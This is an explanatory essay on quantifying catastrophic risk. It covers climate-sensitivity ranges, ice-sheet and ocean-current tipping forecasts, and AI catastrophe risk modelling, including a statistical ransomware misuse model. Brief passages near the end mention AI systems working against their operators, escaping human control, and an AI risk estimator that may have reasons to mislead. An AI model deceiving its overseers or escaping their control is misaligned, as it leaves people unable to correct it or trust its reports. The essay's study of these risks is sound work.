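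Geologists can test this estimate now, unlike many estimates for unprecedented events. If about eight large eruptions are missing from the record of the past 100,000 years, their ash should still be in lake beds, ice or the sea floor. Finding ash from several of them would support the shorter interval, while finding none after a thorough search would be strong evidence against it.

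## The range for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming that would result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nobody has measured such a change from start to finish. By 2019 the concentration was 410 parts per million, 47% higher than in 1750, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) by Allan, Arias and colleagues. They wrote it for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

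Each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect, so a 47% rise should have about 56% of the effect of a doubling. The world had warmed by about 1.1°C since the late 19th century, and dividing 1.1 by 0.56 gives a sensitivity of about 2°C. But this calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases, which added to the warming, and airborne particles from pollution, which offset some of it. It also leaves out the slow response of the oceans, which take centuries to finish warming.

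Climate scientists define sensitivity by an imaginary experiment. In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) suppose that carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. They use the first 150 years of the climate's response to project how much it would warm before settling down, then halve the result. They acknowledge that every such measure refers to "a hypothetical scenario never realized on Earth".

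### Five model runs and two margins

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions of warming. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, and eight colleagues met for five days that July. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), began with simple physics:

1. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, which would warm the surface by about 1°C if nothing else changed.
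2. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, which raises the warming to about 2°C.
3. Snow and ice melt, so the earth reflects less sunlight. This brings the likely figure to 2.4°C, within a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

The effect of clouds was harder to estimate, because low clouds mostly cool the surface and high ones probably warm it. The group relied on three-dimensional computer models of the atmosphere for this. It had five predictions from two American teams, only one of which had been published. Syukuro Manabe's team predicted warmings of about 2, 3 and 3°C, and James Hansen's predicted 3.5 and 3.9°C.

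Charney's group thought Manabe's models underestimated some feedbacks and Hansen's overestimated them. It took 2°C from Manabe's team as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs as an upper bound, and called these bounds "at best informed guesses". To allow for possible errors, it then lowered the lower bound by 0.5°C and raised the upper bound by 1°C, the latter mainly because of high clouds. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

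### The same numbers with different meanings

The group did not say how likely the true value was to fall inside its range. Its summary gives the estimate as 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C. In older statistical usage, the limits set by a probable error contain half the probability, so if the group meant the term that way, the sensitivity had an even chance of lying outside the range. Sherwood and colleagues read the report as making no claim about probability.

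In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range, but called it "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. Its 2007 report had put the lower end at 2°C. The 2013 report gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence gave conflicting results. Making Science Public (2013), a British blog on science and politics, noted that one sceptic accused the panel of hiding good news. The blog itself argued that governments had more to decide without a best estimate to rely on.

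The range narrowed again in the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, and then in the IPCC's next report, in the chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021).

| Assessment | Central value | Range | Claimed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | Near 3°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 3°C | 2 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
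| IPCC, 2013 | None | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 66% |
| | | 2.3 to 4.7°C | 90% |
| Forster and colleagues, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5 to 4°C | At least 66% |
| | | 2 to 5°C | At least 90% |

A range from five model runs and two rounded margins lasted surprisingly long. In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley gave a social explanation, arguing that the range had become an anchor. They said scientists kept the numbers while changing what the numbers meant, and the stable range helped modellers, officials and campaigners work together although each group understood it differently. In *Boundary Objects*, Lahn presents the range as an especially stable example of a concept that links scientists with policymakers. Derbyshire and Morgan pointed out in *Is seeking certainty in climate sensitivity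 measures counterproductive* (2022) that better models had kept reproducing the 1979 range.

Sherwood and colleagues describe one way an anchor could distort the science. Modellers may have discarded plausible models for having a sensitivity outside the accepted range. If so, the models' agreement with the range would be partly circular.

A range can also persist because it is about right. A retrospective, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, found many of the 1979 conclusions still valid after 30 years. Charney's group may have judged the physics well, and later scientists may still have been too reluctant to change its numbers.

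Researchers can get around a committee's consensus by asking its potential members separately. For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and published each one's probabilities. On most subjects, the experts disagreed more than official assessments suggested. Climate sensitivity was an exception, though one expert expected only a few tenths of a degree. The interviews included no seed questions to test the experts' ranges.

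Some scientists may not have a definite probability to report. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* describes an experiment in which climate scientists chose between bets on climate sensitivity. Some scientists' choices did not fit any single set of probabilities. If a person prefers a bet with known odds both to a bet that the sensitivity is above 3°C and to a bet that it is below, no single probability explains both preferences. An interviewer who insists on a number will still get one, but it will leave out that part of the person's uncertainty.

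### Why high values are hard to rule out

The social explanation is least convincing for the upper end of the range, because there is a mathematical reason why 4.5°C was hard to lower. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, start with the warming that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks, about 1.2°C. Suppose the changes that follow each degree of warming, such as more water vapour and less ice, add another 0.6°C. The first 1.2°C then leads to 0.72°C more, which leads to 0.43°C more, and so on. The total is 3°C. In general,

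warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

where f is the feedback factor, 0.6 in this example.

| Feedback factor f | Warming |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | 2.3°C |
| 0.60 | 3.0°C |
| 0.73 | 4.4°C |

The feedback factor, f, rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the warming rises by 0.7°C and then by 1.4°C. Raising f by a further 0.13 would bring the warming to 8.6°C. A symmetric range for f therefore produces a lopsided range for warming, with a long tail of high values. At f = 1 the formula gives infinite warming, which Roe and Baker treat as unphysical.

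They also argued that better knowledge of the feedbacks would not shrink the range much. Suppose f follows a bell curve centered on 0.65. The table shows the effect of halving its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

| Standard deviation of f | Middle 66% of warming | Chance of 4.5 to 8°C | Chance above 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2 to 7.5°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 to 4.7°C | 18% | 2% |

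Roe and Baker are right that the probability of the band just above the old range hardly changes. As the curve narrows, probability moving in from the far tail replaces what leaves the band. But the range as a whole shrinks a great deal. Hannart and his colleagues (2009) made this objection, showing that in the same simple model a smaller spread in the feedbacks reduces the uncertainty in sensitivity almost in proportion. They argue that climate sensitivity "is actually not so unpredictable".

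Hannart and others also questioned how lopsided the curve for sensitivity is. Roe and Armour (2011) replied that making it roughly symmetric would require implausibly large changes in the measurements or the feedbacks.

The long tail matters for climate targets. Holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million would eventually warm the world by about 2°C if the sensitivity is 3°C, but by about 3°C if it is 4.5°C. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reported in 2007 that Myles Allen and David Frame had concluded that naming one concentration as the threshold of danger is probably a bad idea. A government that adjusts its target as the world warms does not need to know in advance how far the tail extends.

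### Three kinds of evidence

Roe and Baker's formula uses only what scientists know about feedbacks. Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the range by adding two other kinds of evidence.

**Process studies** examine each feedback separately, using satellites, weather records and detailed models of clouds. Forster and colleagues add the feedbacks together and find that each degree of warming makes the earth lose 1.16 more watts per square metre to space, with a 90% range of 0.51 to 1.81. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 3.93 watts per square metre, so the earth has to warm until it loses that much more. Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives a warming of 3.4°C. The two ends of the range give 2.2 and 7.7°C, so process studies alone leave a long upper tail.

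**Recent warming** gives another estimate of the sensitivity. By 2019 human activity was trapping about 2.72 watts per square metre more than in 1750. About 0.79 of those watts were still heating the oceans and the rest of the planet, and about 1.1°C of warming had balanced the other 1.93. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.93 watts per square metre, so a rough estimate is 3.93 × 1.1 / 1.93, or 2.2°C. The main uncertainty is how much airborne particles cool the planet. The same calculation gives 3.3°C at the strong end of the IPCC's range for that cooling and 1.6°C at the weak end.

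Some ocean regions have also warmed less than models predict, which has affected clouds in a way that holds down the global temperature. If those regions catch up, future warming will be stronger than the record suggests. Forster and colleagues therefore consider the recent record good evidence against a low sensitivity but not enough on its own to set an upper limit.

Ancient climates provide the best evidence against a high sensitivity. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was 3 to 7°C colder than in the millennia before industrialization. Bubbles in ice cores record how much carbon dioxide the air contained. A sensitivity of 6°C would require cooling at the extreme end of that range and ice sheets that reflected less than half as much extra sunlight as most studies estimate. Evidence from a warm period about three million years ago gives a best estimate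 of 3.2°C, but this evidence is less precise.

Bayes' rule combines the three kinds of evidence by multiplication. In a simple example, the only possible sensitivities are 2, 3 and 5°C, and all are equally likely at first. Each kind of evidence is twice as probable if the true value is 3°C as it is if the value is 2 or 5°C.

| Evidence used | 2°C | 3°C | 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | 25% | 50% | 25% |
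| Two kinds | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All three | 10% | 80% | 10% |

None of the three is strong evidence alone, but together they cut the chance of 5°C from one in three to one in ten. The real calculation does this for a continuous range of values and for many uncertain quantities at once.

The calculation also needs starting probabilities, and there is more than one way to express having no opinion. If every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C is equally likely at first, values above 5°C start with a 75% chance. If instead every rate of heat loss from 0 to 4 watts per degree is equally likely, they start with about 20%. Sherwood and colleagues preferred to start with equal probabilities for the strengths of the separate feedbacks. When they switched to equal probabilities for sensitivity, their 66% range moved from 2.6–3.9°C to 2.8–4.5°C. So the evidence is strong enough to determine the middle of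 the range, but the upper end still depends partly on the starting probabilities.

### When the evidence shares an error

Multiplying is justified only if an error in one kind of evidence does not imply an error in another. If two of the three kinds in the example shared all their errors, they would count as only one kind, and the chance of 5°C would be 17% instead of 10%. Reactor analysts face the same problem when a single cause can disable two pumps.

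Sherwood and colleagues considered possible shared errors one at a time. The most obvious source was the use of climate models, which help to interpret all three kinds of evidence, but the researchers argue that each use relies on a different part of the models. They also found that some shared errors would cancel out. For instance, a mistake about airborne particles would probably push the estimates from recent warming and from the ice age in opposite directions.

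They were more worried about the uneven warming of the oceans, a pattern they assume is temporary. If it is instead a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models miss, both the process studies and the recent record give estimates that are too high. To test this, they assumed that half the variance in the correction for the pattern came from an error common to both kinds of evidence. The 90% range from the two widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because their separate errors were much larger.

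That test depends on the assumed size of the shared error, so they also ran a cruder one that left out each kind of evidence in turn.

| Calculation | 90% range |
|---|---|
| All the evidence | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Curves with fatter tails for many inputs | 2.2 to 4.9°C |
| No process studies | 2.0 to 5.2°C |
| No process studies, all sensitivities equally likely at first | 2.3 to 6.9°C |

They think the last case is too extreme to be plausible because it ignores much of what is known about the physics. After all their tests, they consider a range of 2.0 to 5.7°C defensible, but they advise caution even with that range.

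An error that nobody has thought of could still affect the whole estimate. Climate scientists respond that a strong unknown feedback should have left some sign in the recent record or in ancient climates, unless another unknown effect hid it. This is a good argument against large errors, but it is weaker against moderate ones. The first reactor study defended its list of accidents in a similar way.

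### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC turns such calculations into a few defined phrases. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gives the percentages in a footnote.

| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
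| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

A "very likely" range for climate sensitivity leaves up to a 10% chance that the true value lies outside it, or about 5% at each end if the chance is split equally. A "very likely" upper limit leaves up to a 10% chance that the true value is higher, about double the chance above the top of an equally split range.

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how well experts agree. Both scales can appear in one sentence, as in the approved text on climate sensitivity, which gives a very likely range of 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence), according to an IPCC list of corrections. Forster and colleagues explain that every kind of evidence helps rule out values below 1.5°C, but nobody can yet rule out values above 5°C.

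A probability with a confidence level attached is awkward to use. The text implies roughly a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5°C but adds that the basis for this figure is only moderately good. It does not say whether the chance could be one in ten. However, the confidence level lets readers tell a well-supported 5% from a poorly supported one, which the summary of the first reactor study did not let them do.

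The IPCC also gives no probability for 8 or 10°C, and the calculation could not support one. Suppose the feedback factor has a central value of 0.6 and the chance of more than 5°C is 5%. If the factor follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 8°C is about 0.5%. If it follows the fatter-tailed curve that Sherwood and colleagues used in their tests, the chance is about 1.3%, and the evidence gives little basis for choosing between the two curves.

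Many of the newest climate models had sensitivities above the assessment's range. Forster and colleagues note that some of these models fit recent warming and ancient climates less well. They kept the models to illustrate outcomes that are unlikely but possible.

### The dispute over high values

*The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) still gives 3°C as the latest assessment's best estimate. James Hansen, whose models supplied the upper bound in 1979, thinks this is too low. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), he and his colleagues put the sensitivity at about 4.5°C. They argue that pollution had been offsetting more warming than the IPCC assumes, and that rules on cleaner shipping fuel revealed some of that warming after 2020. Stronger cooling from particles implies a higher sensitivity, and in the rough calculation from recent warming it raised the estimate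 from 2.2 to 3.3°C.

Satellites have measured a rapid increase in the heat the earth is absorbing. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that climate models with low sensitivities have trouble reproducing this trend. This finding is evidence against the bottom of the range, but it does not by itself favour 4.5°C over 3°C.

Evidence from the ice age suggests a lower sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues had not corrected for the geographical pattern of cooling at that time. Vincent Cooper and colleagues did so in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), and their 90% range for all the evidence combined was 2.1 to 4.1°C. Hansen's figure lies outside that range. The disagreement is partly about how cold the ice age was and how strongly particles cool the planet, both of which scientists can measure better. A few more years of cleaner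 shipping will also help show how much warming the pollution had hidden.

### Why the scenario authors refused

Climate sensitivity measures how much a given rise in carbon dioxide warms the planet, but future warming also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit. Charney's group did not address future emissions because it did not consider itself competent to predict human society. In 2000, an IPCC team published 40 emissions scenarios and deliberately assigned no probabilities to them.

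In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected that if the people who wrote the scenarios would not say which were more likely, others who knew less would have to guess. Suppose the chance of exceeding some dangerous temperature is 60% with high emissions and 5% with low emissions. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is about 33%. If high emissions have only a 10% chance, it is about 11%. Without probabilities for the scenarios, the overall chance could be anywhere between 5% and 60%, however well scientists understand the climate.

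Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They said that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, whereas history happens only once and depends on what people choose to do. They also feared that governments would ignore any scenario given a low probability.

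The first argument would also rule out probabilities for climate sensitivity, since those are subjective too and the climate cannot be rerun. The argument about choice is stronger, because a government deciding whether to cut emissions cannot treat its own decision as a chance event, and a published forecast may change what it decides.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues reduce this problem in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019) by asking experts for probabilities of emissions levels in 2100, once assuming business as usual and once assuming a climate policy. They found that when authors give no probabilities, some users pick a few scenarios and others treat all of them as equally likely, much as Schneider had expected. Their method leaves the choice of policy to governments but still provides information about population, technology and economic growth.

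### Ice sheets and deep uncertainty

The IPCC has also held back from assigning a probability on a question of pure physics. If floating ice shelves break up, they may expose ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, and the retreat could then continue inland. Nobody has observed this on a scale that would matter for sea level, and glaciologists disagree about whether it can happen.

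For very high emissions, the 2021 report gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, a range that excludes the disputed processes. Allan and colleagues add that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because of "deep uncertainty" in how ice sheets behave. Uncertainty is called deep when experts cannot agree on the right model or on how probable the alternatives are.

The panel did have some numbers, including those from the ice-sheet experts whom Bamber and Cooke had scored with seed questions, and it used them for projections it labelled low confidence. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a city planning a flood barrier gets a figure for a bad case and a warning not to read it as the far end of an ordinary probability curve. But to decide how much to pay for protection against 2 metres of sea-level rise, the city still needs some view of how likely that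 is.

### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Oceanographers have measured it continuously only since 2004, and it has never come close to shutting down in that time. Allan and colleagues say it will very likely weaken this century, and they have medium confidence that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100.

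In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen gave a date. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095, if emissions continued. The method has three steps:

1. Sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland, which go back to 1870, stand in for the missing measurements of the current.
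2. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens found both changes in the temperatures.
3. They fitted a simple equation for a system moving steadily towards a tipping point, and extended it to the year when recovery would stop.

The equation assumes that a tipping point exists and that the current is approaching it at a steady pace. The range of 2025 to 2095 covers only statistical uncertainty. It leaves out the chance that either assumption is wrong or that the temperatures don't accurately reflect the current.

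Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They repeated the calculation with other temperature records and other ways of representing the current, and the estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065. This shows that the 95% range was far too narrow, like the earlier range for the largest eruptions. The results still include early dates, so they don't show that the circulation is safe.

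Climate models also give conflicting impressions. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), Jonathan Baker and colleagues report that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all 34 models they subjected to extreme greenhouse warming or huge amounts of fresh water. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continued beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions.

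The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak remnant can count as a surviving circulation in one study and as a shutdown in the other. And 70% of model runs is not the same as a 70% probability, because the models share code and assumptions, only some teams ran theirs past 2100, and no one has a record of past collapses under similar conditions to score them against. For a collapse before 2100, the IPCC's medium confidence is vaguer than the Ditlevsens' date but easier to defend.

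## Attempts to apply these methods to AI catastrophe

The first widely discussed probabilities of an AI catastrophe came from asking people, because nobody has a model of one comparable to the ocean models that climate scientists can run when they disagree about the Atlantic circulation.

### Asking people directly

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists estimated the chances of several catastrophes, as did forecasters with good records at predicting more ordinary events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38%.

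Spread evenly over the years to 2100, those figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. The second figure happens to equal the first reactor study's estimate for a core melt. But Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, while the forecasters had only arguments, analogies and their own judgment.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a follow-up study that compared a group of sceptics with a group worried about AI. The sceptics put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. The worried group was persuaded by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

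As with Hinton's estimate, waiting will do little to show which estimate is right. Under Bayes' rule, human survival to 2100 would reduce the odds of the 25% figure against the 0.1% figure by only about a quarter. It would reduce the odds of 3% against 0.38% by less than 3%. To get a number they can check sooner, researchers have to break the catastrophe into smaller parts.

### Tenfold bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned the engineers' method into a procedure for AI, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators:

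1. The assessor lists the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, what its surroundings let it do, and the parts of society it could affect.
2. The assessor looks for hazards under each heading.
3. The assessor traces pathways forward from the system to a harm and backward from the harm to the system, much as reactor analysts do with event trees and fault trees.
4. The assessor places the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them.
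5. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

For likelihood, the procedure uses a short formula, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

If an assessor puts the first probability between 10% and 100%, and each of the other two between 1% and 10%, the product could lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If the three errors are independent and every value in a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 470. That range is wide, but it may be enough to rank risks or show that one is far above an agreed limit.

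The evidence is weaker for the later terms in the formula. Testers can often show that a capability exists, but estimates of how often people would misuse it, and how often misuse would end in disaster, depend much more on judgment.

Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why reactor methods don't transfer easily. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network that way. Training can change how the system behaves, and an advanced system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare such a system to "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". An AI working against its operators would be as hard to model as the saboteurs Rasmussen's team left out of its calculation.

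### A ransomware attack, number by number

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, went further and tried to put ranges on every step. AI companies test what a model can do and add safeguards when it passes a threshold. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), SaferAI's researchers argue that these tests measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They propose that developers estimate the risk, outside experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance.

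In December 2025 the group published nine models of cyberattacks. Each one estimates the yearly damage from a single kind of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The most fully explained model is about ransomware. In it, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's files and encrypts the originals, then demands payment to unlock the originals and keep the copies secret. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) begins by estimating how many gangs would do this without help from AI.

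| Group | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who rent ransomware from its makers | 3 × 150 + 5 × 50 | 700 |
| Those who are gangs of about ten | A third, rounded down | 200 |
| Gangs that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Gangs that both steal and encrypt files | 40% | 32 |
| Gangs that get in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

Some of these inputs have better support than others. The 29% comes from a survey of real incidents. The 150 criminals for each large ransomware maker is a guess based on one maker, LockBit, which had about 190 at its peak. Sources conflicted on the share that steal and encrypt. One reported stolen data in 96% of ransomware cases, and another reported a second form of extortion in about 41% of attacks. The team used 40% because the second source was closest to what they needed. Doubling that share would double the estimated number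 of gangs.

The team gave a range of 1 to 40 gangs, meant to run from the 5% to the 95% quantile. It got the ends of the range by setting several of the shares low at once, or high at once. If errors in the shares are independent, they are unlikely to all fall on the same side, so the range may be too wide. Reviewers found the opposite fault, too narrow a range, in the first reactor study.

To estimate the number of attempts, the team assumed that half of all attacks fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and perhaps succeed, for an average of 4.25 days. Six people working full time could then start about six attacks a week. The team cut this to three, or about 150 a year, because a small gang would struggle to manage more. A separate estimate from past attacks gave 350 a year, and the team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Neither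 estimate is based on a count of attempts, because attackers don't publish their failures.

Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year produce 2,000 attacks. The remaining factors are the chance of success and the damage. The team divides the chance of success into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. In the table below, only the first two figures without AI come from the team's model, and the rest are invented to show how the calculation works.

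| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of succeeding at each of five steps | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12.5 million | $70 million |

No input rises by more than half, but the expected damage rises more than fivefold, so every step in such a model needs good evidence.

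### From test scores to crime

To estimate the effect of AI, the team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team used two sets of test problems for AI systems: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws in software. The experts estimated what each factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. There were ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

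A Monte Carlo calculation combined the results. The experts expected AI to increase the damage from this kind of attack, and more so once AI could solve all the problems. The average increase was above the 75th percentile of the distribution, so a few very high values accounted for much of it. Murray and colleagues describe the figures as illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

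The link between test scores and crime is the weakest part of the evidence. The team gave the experts simple calibration exercises but counted all nine equally, whereas Cooke's method weights experts by their accuracy. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. The team also tested one of the specialists who reviewed its starting estimates, by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent. Murray and colleagues report that the reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer would catch a large mistake, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

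Nine experts took weeks to complete one risk model, so the team used a language model simulating five specialists to complete the other eight risk models. On the ransomware model, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the language model's.

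In two of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 appeared to *reduce* the damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, and it also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones it started from. The second reason is a matter of arithmetic. The team calculates the average of a quantity as

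(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With a range of 1 to 40 gangs and a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If an estimator then raises the most likely value to 11 but narrows the range to 8 to 14, the average falls to 11, and the model's estimate of crime falls with it.

These models can at least be tested against what happens. One predicts that gangs will carry out many more attacks of this kind once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see such an increase. The test will be imperfect because defences and AI are changing at the same time.

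Murray and colleagues thought that the method would also work for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. But this risk does not exist without AI, so the method has no baseline to start from, and there is no equivalent of the LockBit records. The team has since chosen a more qualitative approach to the risk.

### Missing scenarios and linked steps

Several of these researchers, including Murray, Wisakanto and Lohn, later co-wrote a paper on the weaknesses of their field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

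Most models treat their inputs as independent, which is a weakness because an AI that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose each of five steps has either a 30% or a 70% chance of success, depending on how capable AI turns out to be, and the two are equally likely. If the steps vary independently, an attack succeeds 3.1% of the time on average. If they are all hard or all easy together, it succeeds 8.5% of the time. The ransomware model captures part of this dependence because it draws all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together. Modelling every link takes a lot of information, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

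The models also mostly assume that conditions stay fixed. In reality, profitable attacks attract more criminals, and companies that lose money improve their defences. These two effects would change the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds because they cover only some possible scenarios. This holds only if the estimates don't overstate the probability of the scenarios they do cover. The reactor study also left out some possible accidents, but physics limited how a reactor's fuel could melt, while nothing similar limits what a general-purpose AI might do.

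The most serious problem is the lack of outcomes to check the models against. Researchers can test whether a model's results change wildly when they adjust an input, but a stable model can still be wrong. Trials in which novices attempt a task with and without AI would directly test single steps. The workshop also favoured running several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which defence to buy first, which would be useful unless both shared the same mistaken assumption.

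Using language models to make the estimates worsens this last problem. Jackson and colleagues worry that an AI estimating the danger of AI may share the blind spots of the system under study, or even have reasons to mislead.

### Writing the scenario and pricing it

A model can't include a disaster that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A second group, made up of insurance underwriters, then estimates the likelihood and cost of each and sends the stories back for more detail. Decision-makers get a summary of the results. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to stay independent, which seems wise, because people who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely.

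One precedent cited for applying these methods to AI catastrophe is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the time, the wind and the amount of radioactive caesium in the car. No such attack had happened, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

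That precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate what the bomb would cost if it went off, but not how likely it was to go off. In the simplest model, the expected yearly loss is the rate of events multiplied by their average cost. An event that costs $20 billion and happens once in 200 years adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. If the true rate were once in 20,000 years, it would add $1 million. Underwriters usually estimate such rates from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe.

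Detail also makes a story's probability harder to estimate. A bombing at a particular corner, at eleven in the morning, in a particular wind, has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. A useful probability has to cover all similar attacks, and someone has to decide how broad that group is. The stories are still useful without a probability, because they add scenarios that analysts might otherwise leave out.

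### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for when ignorance matters more than chance. He explains the alternative with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. You are then asked how likely a star is on the next roll.

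- **Belief** counts only the evidence for a star. One side certainly has one, so belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides certainly have no star, so plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** might be 1/3, if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If you turned over the remaining sides, all three numbers would become the same.

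For AI, Lohn would ask each expert how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and count the rest as ignorance. A probability of 25% could then mean 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance, or 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 ignorance. A minister would probably want to know which of these it meant. The sceptics and the worried group in the follow-up study could agree on the evidence for extinction and differ only about the evidence against it.

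The method becomes problematic when an analyst combines experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn works through the possibilities with two standard rules, named after Arthur Dempster and Ronald Yager.

| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
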